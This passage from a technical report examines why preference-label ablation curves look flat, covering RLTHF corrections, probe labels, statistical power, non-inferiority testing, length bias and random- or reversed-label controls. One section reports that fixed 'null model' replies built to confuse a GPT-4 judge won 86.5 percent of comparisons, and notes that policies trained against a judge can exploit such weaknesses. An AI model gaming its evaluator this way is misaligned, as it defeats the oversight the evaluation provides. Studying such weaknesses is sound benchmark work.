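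4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels that seem most reliable. The cycle then repeats.

The researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset and had the final reward model label the rest. They then trained a policy on the labels with direct preference optimization. They report the percentage of comparisons in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained policy to the policy from before this training.

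| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o and targeted corrections | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The targeted corrections covered 6 percent of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7 percent of the Reddit pairs, yet they outperformed the full set of human labels on both. The leads are small, about two standard errors with 4,000 test prompts.

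On the summaries, GPT-4o's labels alone came within a point of the full human set, but on HH-RLHF they did not improve the policy. Human corrections were necessary for accurate labels. In a test on HH-RLHF with the smaller GPT-4o mini, five rounds without human corrections raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0 to 75.7 percent, compared with 87.7 percent when people made corrections.

The researchers did not train on the same human labels without any AI labels, so we can't tell how well the corrections, about 9,700 on HH-RLHF, would have worked alone. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini made almost no difference to the final win rate on summaries. Corrections can apparently make up for a weaker AI judge, but this doesn't show that they would work without any AI judge.

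The researchers also altered the "human" labels in these experiments. They trained a reward model on all the original human annotations, then reversed every label that did not match its predictions. This changed 25 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in the Reddit set. Each label was then in effect the prediction of a model trained on the complete dataset, so the 6 percent carried information from the other 94 percent.

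Cleaning the labels made sense because the method selects the pairs where annotators' mistakes are concentrated, but it means the experiment does not show what 9,700 ordinary human labels would achieve. Cleaning raised the win rate of the full HH-RLHF set from 51.0 to 55.7 percent, a larger gain than the targeted corrections' lead over that set. The cleaning probably also explains how the reward model reached 89.6 percent accuracy on a dataset where annotators agree only about 63 percent of the time.

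### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif use a model's internal activity in place of an AI judge. They train a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, then use it to label up to 50,000 more pairs for training the policy. On HH-RLHF the probe is correct about 58 to 62 percent of the time.

To test how useful these labels are, they used direct preference optimization and an AI judge to compare the resulting policies with policies trained directly on true labels. For four of the five models, direct training overtook the probe between 1,000 and 2,500 true labels. For Gemma 3 4B, 1,000 were enough. Spreading the labels therefore helped about as much as having two to five times as many true labels, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold increase.

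The probe's labels compare better with true labels under IPO, a related training method, but winning under IPO is weak evidence that the labels were good. On HH-RLHF, IPO policies trained on the probe's labels beat those trained on 50,000 true labels for three of the five models. On the other two datasets, IPO policies trained on the probe's labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten comparisons.

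The count of 500 labels also leaves out another 500 held-out examples that Galatolo and Beloucif used to choose the learning rate. The comparison is fair because both sides used that learning rate, but a team starting from nothing would need about 1,000 examples to repeat the procedure.

### Labels that tune the settings

This problem is older than RLHF for language models. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver and colleagues (2018) pointed out that researchers were tuning their settings on labelled validation sets much larger than the labelled training data. According to *DMT* (2020), in most earlier work on the image dataset CIFAR-10, researchers held back 5,000 labelled images for tuning, which was more labelled images than they used for training.

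A realistic validation set would often be too small to help. Oliver and colleagues calculated that estimating an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, takes nearly 20,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality gives about this number. For n examples and a margin ε, the chance of a larger mistake is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

and setting this to 0.05 with ε = 0.01 gives n ≈ 18,400. The methods under comparison often differed by a point or less. When the validation set was a tenth the size of the training set, it could not tell them apart.

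The same problem recurred in research on language models. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) noted that earlier work had used many held-out examples to choose prompts and settings for models that supposedly learned from a handful. When they chose prompts using only the handful, the results were barely better than with random selection and much worse than with held-out examples. They concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated what models could learn from a few examples.

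Recent experiments still rely on such judgements. Asghari and colleagues saved a copy of the standard method's policy every 160 batches and kept the one that did best on 1,000 test prompts. A run on 200,000 choices produces about 20 copies, so testing them all takes about 20,000 extra judgements from the reward model, as many as the new method's entire budget. The label count leaves out these judgements, which helped the baseline and so make the new method's advantage look smaller.

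Validation labels convey little information to the finished model, however many there are. Picking the best of 100 settings adds at most seven bits, even if the choice takes 5,000 labels. Leaving these labels out hardly affects an estimate of how much information the training needed, but it can lead to a serious undercount of the judgements people had to make.

### A ledger for one pipeline

The ledger below lists the human input to the HH-RLHF experiment in *RLTHF*. Only the first row is in the 6 percent.

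| Human input | Amount | Would a new team need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted corrections | About 9,700 pairs | Yes |
| Annotations used to clean the labels | 161,000 pairs | Not if its annotators were very careful |
| Preferred answers used to train the policy beforehand | 161,000 answers, from the same annotations | Yes, or another trained policy |
| Conversations for the model to answer | 161,000 | Yes, from its own users or writers |
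| Task description and criteria | A few sentences | Yes |
| Check of GPT-4o's easiest labels | Under 0.1 percent of pairs | Yes |
| Human feedback used to train GPT-4o and the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unpublished | Only through the price of using them |

The amounts can't be added into a meaningful total, because a sentence of instructions and a comparison are different units, and two of the rows draw on the same annotations. But the experiment used every human label in the HH-RLHF training set, most of them more than once.

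A new team could still save most of the labelling, but it would not necessarily use less human input. Asking about more informative pairs reduces both new labelling and total human input, because people no longer judge pairs that would have taught the model almost nothing. Using labels from GPT-4o reduces only the number of new human labels, because GPT-4o draws on judgements that people made earlier for other purposes. A flat label-ablation curve for this pipeline could therefore show that new labels add little, even though the objective still depends on a large amount of older human judgement.

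### What a budget needs to know

A practitioner can reasonably reply that the older judgements don't matter. OpenAI has already paid for the feedback that trained GPT-4o, so a team deciding how to spend its money only needs to know what the next label costs and how much it helps.

Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1 or more, and of an AI label at less than one cent. At $1 per human label and one cent per AI label, human labels for all of HH-RLHF would cost $161,000. Labelling a quarter of it with GPT-4o and paying for 9,700 corrections would cost about $10,000. Careful corrections may cost more than $1, but the second plan stays cheaper until they reach about $16 each. Marginal cost is the right figure for choosing between these plans, and a full accounting would not add anything useful.

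The marginal cost stays low only while the stored judgements suit the new objective. Galatolo and Beloucif also studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with many cultural backgrounds. Preferred and rejected answers produced distinguishable patterns of internal activity in pretrained models, but the difference shrank or disappeared in versions already trained on mainstream preferences. They suggest that these later versions make poor judges for other populations. Lambert says AI labels have low noise but high bias, so buying more of them would mostly repeat the same mistakes. A team serving one of these populations might have to pay people for many of the labels that GPT-4o supplied cheaply for HH-RLHF.

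## Tests of whether a benchmark can register the difference

A flat label-ablation curve is informative only if the test would have shown a difference had there been one. A test can miss a real difference if it has too few items, if the experiment has too few training runs, or if scores are close to the maximum or to chance. It can also miss one if judges reward style or length, or if the items don't involve anything the extra labels taught.

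### How many comparisons a test needs

In the happy-text experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the model trained on 5,000 labels won 48 percent of 1,024 comparisons with the model trained on 20,000. The standard error of a win rate p over n comparisons is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which is 1.6 points here. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 points, on each side, so it runs from 44.9 to 51.1 percent. The two models could be equally good, or the 20,000-label model could really win 55 percent of the time.

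A team can calculate in advance how many comparisons it needs. By convention, a test should have a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. The second figure is the test's power. If the true win rate differs from 50 percent by d, the number of comparisons needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

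The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit, the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power, and 0.25 is the approximate value of p(1 − p) when p is near 50 percent.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

With 1,024 comparisons, a team can reliably detect only win rates of about 54.4 percent or more. Popular benchmarks are often smaller. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists 805 prompts for AlpacaEval 2.0, 500 for Arena-Hard-Auto and 80 for MT-Bench, all of which use a language model as the judge. If each prompt gave a plain win or loss, a team could reliably detect win rates of about 55 percent or more on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 56 percent or more on Arena-Hard-Auto.

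Differences of about a point matter for label-ablation curves. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percent, so a team that halves its labels should expect to lose about that much.

Testing both models on the same items makes a small difference easier to detect. In the invented experiment, two copies of a model scored 71 and 70 percent on 1,000 items. If one copy was right and the other wrong on 10 percent of the items, the standard error of the difference is 1 point. With a separate set of 1,000 items for each copy, it would be 2 points. Detecting a true one-point difference with 80 percent power would take about 7,800 shared items, or about 33,000 separate items per model.

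### Variation between training runs

These calculations apply only to the particular models tested. Another training run on the same number of labels would produce a somewhat different model, and a team that wants to compare label budgets has to allow for that. Suppose the true win rate varies between pairs of training runs with a standard deviation of τ. With k pairs of runs and n comparisons in total, the standard error is roughly

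√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

If τ is 3 points, one pair of runs and 1,024 comparisons give an interval of plus or minus 6.6 points, about twice the width of the earlier one. Unlimited comparisons would narrow it only to 5.9 points. Five pairs of runs that share the same 1,024 comparisons would narrow it to 4.0 points, so extra training runs can narrow the interval more than extra test items. In practice the team also has to estimate τ, which widens the interval further when there are few runs. Ziegler and colleagues trained each model once, so nobody can estimate τ from their comparison.

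### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

A win rate of 48 percent in 1,024 comparisons is not significantly different from 50 percent, since two equal models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The data are consistent with equality, but they are also consistent with a 55 percent win rate for the 20,000-label model.

A weaker test is more likely to find no significant difference. With only 100 comparisons, even a 41 percent win rate would not differ significantly from 50 percent. A team could therefore make almost any cut in labels look harmless by testing on few enough prompts.

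An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin M, the smallest loss that would matter. It then assumes that the loss is at least that large and checks whether the data rule this out. Drug regulators use a one-sided version, the non-inferiority test, to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, writes C for the effect of the old drug and T for the effect of the new one. The hypothesis to reject is

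C − T ≥ M

The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95 percent interval for C − T is below M. A full equivalence test also requires the lower end to be above −M. The first, one-sided test is usually enough for label budgets, since the question is whether fewer labels reduce performance.

Suppose Ziegler and colleagues had decided in advance that the 5,000-label model would fail if the interval for the 20,000-label model's win rate reached 55 percent. That interval reaches 55.1 percent on the happy-text task and 56.1 percent on the descriptive one, so the 5,000-label model would narrowly fail on both. It would pass easily with a limit of 60 percent, so a team that sets the limit after seeing the results can choose the outcome.

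If two models really are equal, a team needs about 19,600 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap between them is less than one point.

### Assay sensitivity

Even with a narrow interval, a test may be unable to tell good from bad. Drug trials have the same problem, because when a trial finds that two drugs give similar results, both may have worked or neither may have. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of the international guideline ICH E10, therefore requires such a trial to have assay sensitivity, the ability to tell a drug that works from one that works less well or not at all.

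The guideline gives depression as one example of a condition where this is difficult. Patients on a placebo often improve, and well-run trials often fail to show that an effective drug is better than a placebo. A trial that compared a new antidepressant with an old one, without a placebo group, could easily find no difference even if the new drug did nothing.

Researchers can support assay sensitivity with past trials in which the old drug reliably beat a placebo, provided that the new trial is similar and well run. They can also include a placebo group in the new trial. If the old drug beats the placebo there, the trial can detect an effect. A sensitivity check does the same for a benchmark by testing whether it separates systems already known to differ in the relevant respect and by a relevant amount. A benchmark that separates GPT-2 from a 2026 model may still miss the effect of 9,000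 extra labels.

The same reasoning limits the margin, which cannot be larger than the effect the old drug reliably has. The FDA guidance gives the example of the heart attack drug reteplase. Earlier trials had shown that the standard drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. Regulators decided that a new drug should keep at least half of the 2.1 points, so the reteplase trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

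For a label budget, the corresponding effect is the gain from the full set of labels over no informative labels, measured on the same test. In one version of the invented experiment, the starting model scores 70 percent and 10,000 labels raise the score to 71 percent. That gain could easily be noise, so no margin is valid. The team might find 100 labels no worse than 10,000, but it could find the same for zero labels.

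The experiment by Ziegler and colleagues was better able to register a difference, because the 5,000-label model beat the starting model 88 percent of the time on happy text. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a score gap of 2.0, while 55.1 percent, the unfavourable end of the interval, corresponds to a gap of 0.2. Leaving aside variation between runs, the last 15,000 labels would therefore have added at most about a tenth as much as the first 5,000. This holds only for qualities that the labelers noticed.

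ICH E10 also warns that researchers have less incentive to avoid some mistakes in a non-inferiority trial. Most mistakes make it harder to show that a drug beats a placebo, whereas some make it easier to show non-inferiority, such as enrolling patients who would have recovered anyway or failing to make sure that patients take the drug. Easy prompts and inattentive raters similarly help a team that hopes to use a label-ablation curve to show that few labels are enough, so the team has less reason to fix them.

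### Ceilings and floors

Changing the scoring can sometimes make a test with a ceiling more sensitive. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models every question six times and used the results to estimate how each model would do in 16 attempts at a family, four at each variant.

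The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. All five scored 100 percent when one correct answer out of 16 was enough. When all 16 had to be correct, they averaged 86 percent.

The study also includes an ablation, though of reasoning effort instead of labels. These are the scores, in percent, of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with more and less reasoning before each answer:

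| Score | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers correct | 100 | 100 |
| A single answer correct | 95.6 | 90.9 |
| All 16 answers correct | 80.5 | 63.1 |

A researcher who looked only at the first row would conclude that the extra reasoning was useless. The choice of questions matters just as much. By the strictest measure, lower effort reduced the model's score by 42.4 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks but only 3.1 on visual ones, so an ablation curve on the visual questions alone would have been nearly flat.

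Strict scoring widens the gap between models partly because a family counts only if all 16 answers are right. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97.8 percent of the time would get all 16 right in only 70 percent of families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has that single-try score but manages 92.4 percent, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. Claude Opus 5.5 trails it by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict score, about four and a half times as much. The margin of error on the difference roughly triples, from 3.0 to 8.7 points, if the two models' errors are independent. The strict score therefore separates these models better, but by much less than the larger gap suggests.

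Strict scoring can also make weak models score too low to tell apart. On spatial questions, the two weakest models got all 16 answers right in only 5.7 and 9.2 percent of families, with wide, overlapping intervals. A team whose models range from weak to strong may need to report more than one score.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel got wrong. This helps the exam separate strong models, but it means the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

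### Judges who reward style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers, using 0.3 to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal or better. Adding more data soon stopped improving the ratings.

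Tests of specific abilities gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20 percent before training on general imitation data and 15 percent after it, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. Training on imitation data made for this kind of question raised the score to 27 percent. The general data had mostly taught the models ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model did so 13 percent of the time and the trained model up to 81 percent.

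The flat ratings correctly reflected that more general imitation data did not make the models more capable. But the raters missed the loss of factual accuracy and greatly underestimated the gap between the models and ChatGPT. They could detect some differences, because ratings rose when the researchers used larger starting models. The researchers had removed coding questions from the human test because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the ratings could not reflect any change in coding ability.

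Later evidence supports the finding about small datasets less well than the finding about raters. Ye and colleagues later got high scores on competition mathematics from 817 examples, starting from a much stronger model. But in 2024 experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-4o still strongly preferred the answers of a model that solved far fewer problems.

### Length as a substitute for labels

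Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with ordinary reward models, and then again with a reward that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length that the researchers chose. AI judges, standing in for people, compared the results with the model from before this training. The table shows win rates in percent.

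| Preference data | Learned reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human comparisons) | 58 | 56 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 58 | 59 |
| RLCD (machine-made comparisons) | 63 | 64 |

The WebGPT reward model was trained on 19,600 human comparisons, while the length reward used none. On this test, a label-ablation curve could stay nearly flat down to zero labels if the policy learned to write longer answers from something other than the labels. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the test could not have detected a moderate advantage for the learned reward.

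Length also explains much of what the reward models learned. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2 percent of the WebGPT policy's gain in reward remained, though 53 percent remained on Stack Exchange. When they balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to chance.

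The judges responded to more than length, however. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 percent of the WebGPT comparisons, even though those answers were longer than those of the policy trained on length. That policy had apparently learned something else, perhaps to give more detail. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model helped, since the win rate fell to 53 percent without it.

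Benchmark designers have since tried to correct for length, as AlpacaEval 2.0 does with its length-controlled win rate, but this protects against only one bias. Zheng and colleagues submitted "null models", which give the same fixed reply to every prompt. One reply designed to confuse the judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent, while the best verified real model at the time had 57.5 percent. Fixed replies that merely praised themselves scored less than 1 percent, so the judge, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, could still mark down useless answers that weren't designed to confuse it. The same text may not work on newer judges. The result matters most when a policy is trained against the judge that will later score it, because training could find such a weakness without anyone intending it.

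### Totals that hide changes

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, kept the number of labels fixed and removed part of the text. They cut every answer in a set of preference pairs to its first half, trained a reward model on what was left, and compared it with one trained on the full answers. These are the two models' RewardBench scores in percent:

| Part of RewardBench | Full answers | First half only |
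|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.7 | 73.2 |
| Hard chat | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| Safety | 82.2 | 80.7 |
| Reasoning | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| Total | 75.9 | 75.9 |

The totals are almost identical, but chat fell by more than 7 points and reasoning rose by about as much. Two models can therefore have the same total after learning different things. The scores are single values without intervals, so some of these changes may be due to chance. On another dataset, cutting the answers in half raised the reasoning score from 59.8 to 83.7. The cut can hardly have improved the model's understanding of reasoning that much, so the score probably depends heavily on something else, such as answer length or variation between runs.

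The researchers also trained policies on the shortened data with direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-controlled win rate was 21.5 percent before training, 24.9 percent with full answers, 25.2 percent with half and 21.1 percent with a quarter. Training on full answers raised the win rate by only about 3.4 points. With 805 prompts, the margin of error on such a difference is roughly 4 points if the models' errors are independent. By the standard for drug trials, this test cannot establish that half of each answer works as well as the whole, because it barely shows that training on whole answers helped.

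The first half of an answer may still contain most of the useful information, for example if it states the conclusion. A test with answers that go wrong only near the end would help settle this. Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened answers may improve scores while moving models further from human values.

Even a sensitive benchmark can measure the wrong property. Reward-model benchmarks usually report accuracy, but Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a policy much more slowly than an inaccurate one. This happens when the accurate model gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write, which leaves the policy little to learn from. In their theorem, the minimum training time grows as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold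 smaller variance raises the minimum tenfold. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. If extra labels mainly help a reward model spread out its scores for the answers a policy writes, accuracy could stay flat while the policies trained with that reward model improve.

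## Experiments that separate the explanations

Experiments can show why a label-ablation curve is flat by changing the labels themselves as well as their number. Researchers already do this to study how language models use worked examples in a prompt and what a model's internal states contain.

### Random and reversed labels in prompts

A language model can pick up a task from labelled examples in its prompt, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", without changing its weights. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 such examples and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, with up to 175 billion parameters, in two set-ups each. Random labels lowered scores by at most about 5 points, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

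Using more than eight examples hardly helped, whether the labels were correct or random. The examples helped mostly by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible answers. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels, models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points.

These averages hid large exceptions. On a hate-speech dataset, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found a gap of about 80 points between correct labels and entirely wrong ones. Where wrong labels made little difference, the model could often barely do the task anyway. The paper measures the share of the improvement that depends on correct labels:

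(correct-label score − random-label score) / (correct-label score − score with no examples)

The apparent effect of random labels also depends on the measure. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the right label. Random labels lowered that probability for Llama 2 70B on all nine tasks. Accuracy often changed much less, since it changes only when the model's top answer does.

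Reversed labels contradict what the model has already learned, whereas random labels only remove information. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in every example, so that good reviews were labeled "negative". The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the original labels, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 percent, so it usually followed the reversed labels. Small models mostly kept to the original meanings. Large models also did much better than small ones when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". A model that can learn from labels can therefore still hardly need them on a familiar task.

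Kossen and colleagues found that models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary letters more slowly and reversed labels slowest. Even with as many examples as the prompt could hold, models remained less certain about reversed labels.

Recent open models also resist reversal. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that prompts cannot make them flip their labels. On one set of film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct matched the correct labels 90.4 percent of the time with no examples, 92.5 percent with eight correct examples, and 47.4 percent with eight reversed ones. The reversed examples therefore raised its agreement with the reversed labels from about 10 to 53 percent, a large increase that still left the model close to chance on the reversed task.

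Other results suggest that reversal is difficult but possible. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all its models, including some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, learned reversed labels on some tasks. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed substantially more examples to reverse sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on pictures that contradict what they had learned to expect. Sixteen examples made correct answers about these pictures much more likely without much affecting answers about ordinary pictures. These models are weaker than the leading closed ones, which may respond differently.

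Models learn reversed labels better from fine-tuning than from examples in a prompt. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 27B whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. The model struggled severely with examples in the prompt and did much better after fine-tuning. Prompt experiments may therefore exaggerate how hard it is to override a prior with the training used in most label-ablation studies.

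### Control tasks for probes

A probe is trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal states. A high score may mean that the states contain the property or that the probe learned the task from its training labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) separated these possibilities with a second task. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. They defined selectivity as the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the random one.

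| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probes perform equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could learn almost any assignment of tags, so its score of 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about the language model.

Hewitt and Liang also cut the training set from about 40,000 sentences to 4,000 and 400. Selectivity rose, which suggests that the real task needs fewer examples than the random one. Comparing these two label-ablation curves doesn't show why. The language model could have already organised words by part of speech, or the real task could be far simpler, because random tags follow no rule and have to be memorised word by word.

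A capable learner can also shrink the gap between its scores on real and random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that used the pretrained model itself scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. Judged by that gap alone, it would have looked like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's reasoning help it reach a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could make use of position alone. The paper therefore includes two controls. The first gives all states at the same position the same random label, to measure how much a probe can learn from position alone. The second shuffles the real labels among states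 at the same position, so the labels keep only information about position.

A team studying preferences could treat answer length in the same way. It would group its answer pairs by how much longer one answer is than the other, then shuffle the labels within each group. The shuffled labels would preserve any general preference for longer answers, but little else. If a model trained on them scored as well as one trained on the real labels, the test would give no evidence that the real labels had taught the model anything beyond length.

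### Five additions to a label curve

These methods suggest five additions:

- A zero-information control shuffles the labels and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.
- An arbitrary or reversed target shows how many labels the same model needs when its prior is no help. The poems about the sun were a small example. The team has to score the model against the new target.
- A weaker or different starting model shows how much the result depends on pretraining. Published checkpoints are convenient because they share an architecture, but the weaker model must still be able to learn. Mao and colleagues report that one early OLMo 2 checkpoint reached 97.5 percent on questions about invented facts but only 8.5 percent on arithmetic, both after training with correct rewards. Its failure at arithmetic was therefore not a general inability to learn.
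- Newly written test items rule out memorised answers. Kossen and colleagues asked models which of two researchers had written each of their private messages, and almost all the models beat guessing. Dates can also help. Galatolo and Beloucif repeated a probing experiment with Llama 2, released in July 2023, and preference data released that November, and got similar results. Memorised labels can't explain that, though general knowledge of what people like still could.
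- A sensitivity check runs the same test on a model already known to be worse.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. Memorisation of test items has its own column because using new test items affects it differently from other kinds of prior knowledge.

| Addition | Simple target | Helpful prior | Memorised test items | Insensitive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Near chance | Often near the full score | Often near the full score | Often near the full score |
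| Arbitrary or reversed target | Few labels are enough | Few labels fail, many work | Few labels fail, many may work | No clear prediction |
| Weaker or different starting model | Curve stays flat and high | Curve becomes steeper | Score falls if this model has not seen the items | Score hardly changes |
| Newly written test items | No change | No change | Score falls | No change unless the items test something new |
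| Sensitivity check | Passes | Passes | May fail if both systems saw the items | Fails |

No single row is enough to separate the explanations. A high score with random labels fits three of them. A low score with random labels doesn't prove that the target is simple, because a model may represent several relevant concepts but need a few correct labels to select the one people mean, and random labels would leave it near chance. Testing an arbitrary target helps, because a few labels should be enough to learn it only if it is simple for that model.

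### The invented example, resolved

In the invented experiment at the start of this report, models trained on 10,000, 1,000 and 100 comparisons scored 71, 71 and 70 percent, where guessing would score 50. The numbers below are also invented. The "other target" is an arbitrary rule in the simple-target version and the reversed labels in the other versions. The team flips 29 percent of the arbitrary rule's labels at random to make them as noisy as the annotators' choices.

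| Run | Simple target | Helpful prior | Insensitive test | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real labels | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 random labels | 50 | 69 | 70 | 60 |
| Other target, 100 labels | 70 | 52 | Not run | 58 |
| Other target, 10,000 labels | 71 | 70 | Not run | 70 |
| Model known to be worse | 58 | 60 | 70 | 66 |

In the simple-target version, the model learns an unfamiliar rule almost perfectly from 100 real labels and nothing from random ones. This shows that the real labels matter, and 100 are enough because the rule is simple.

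With a helpful prior, the model scores 69 without any informative labels. Since it picks the originally preferred answer 69 percent of the time, it would start at 31 on the reversed target. After 100 labels, it scores 52 on that target, so the labels had a large effect, although overcoming the prior completely took many more. The first 100 real labels looked sufficient because the model did nearly as well without them.

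The random-label scores in the helpful-prior and insensitive-test versions differ by one point, which is within the noise. The sensitivity check distinguishes the two versions. If a model known to be much worse also scores 70, the flat curve isn't evidence about the objective, and the team needs a better test before it does more training runs.

The mixed case is probably closer to most real experiments. Suppose the starting model scores 55 before training. Random labels raise this to 60, perhaps by teaching the answer format, and real labels raise it to 70. Correct labels then account for (70 − 60) / (70 − 55), or about two thirds, of the improvement, by the formula in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. The reversed target needs more than 100 labels, so the prior helped as well. The test does distinguish the good model from the bad one, but by only 4 points.

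The team might then write new test items and get scores of 69, 67 and 62 for the three real label budgets. This would mean that memorised items caused part of the original flatness. The team could fairly conclude that 100 labels helped, that pretraining supplied much of the rest, and that later labels were more useful than the first test indicated. They could not reliably assign each cause an exact share, because the effects can interact.

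### Objections to the controls

An arbitrary target as complex as the real one is hard to find, because nobody can state the length of "be helpful" in bits, and any such length would depend on the language used. Reversing the labels gives the closest match, since it adds only one instruction to the original rule. But the prior works against a reversed target and may be neutral towards an arbitrary one, so reversal can exaggerate how many labels an unfamiliar target needs. Renaming the labels "foo" and "bar" avoids this problem but lets the model keep using the concept it has already learned. A team can partly address these problems by testing several arbitrary rules, from very short to fairly intricate, and reporting the range.

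The training method has to stay the same for every target. Bornschein and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B on a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even along a string of 20 digits. With 300 examples in the prompt, the model struggled to reach 2 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning reached 100 percent with about 100 examples. A team that used prompts for its arbitrary target and fine-tuning for its real one could mistake the effect of the method for a difference between the targets.

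Reversed labels may also conflict with safety training. If people preferred a refusal over bomb-making instructions, the reversed label rewards the instructions, and a model may fail to follow it for reasons unrelated to the number of labels. Ordinary instruction tuning alone makes models somewhat less likely to follow reversed labels. When Wei and colleagues reversed every label, PaLM's accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31 percent, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below random guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored the ability to follow reversed labels by training models on examples with arbitrary symbols for labels.

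The simplest precautions are to leave out safety-related pairs and to start from a model without safety training. A team could also tell the model that the labels are reversed. A short instruction like this greatly improved Bornschein and colleagues' fine-tuned models. But the instruction is also human input, and it gives the model most of what it would otherwise have to learn from the reversed labels.

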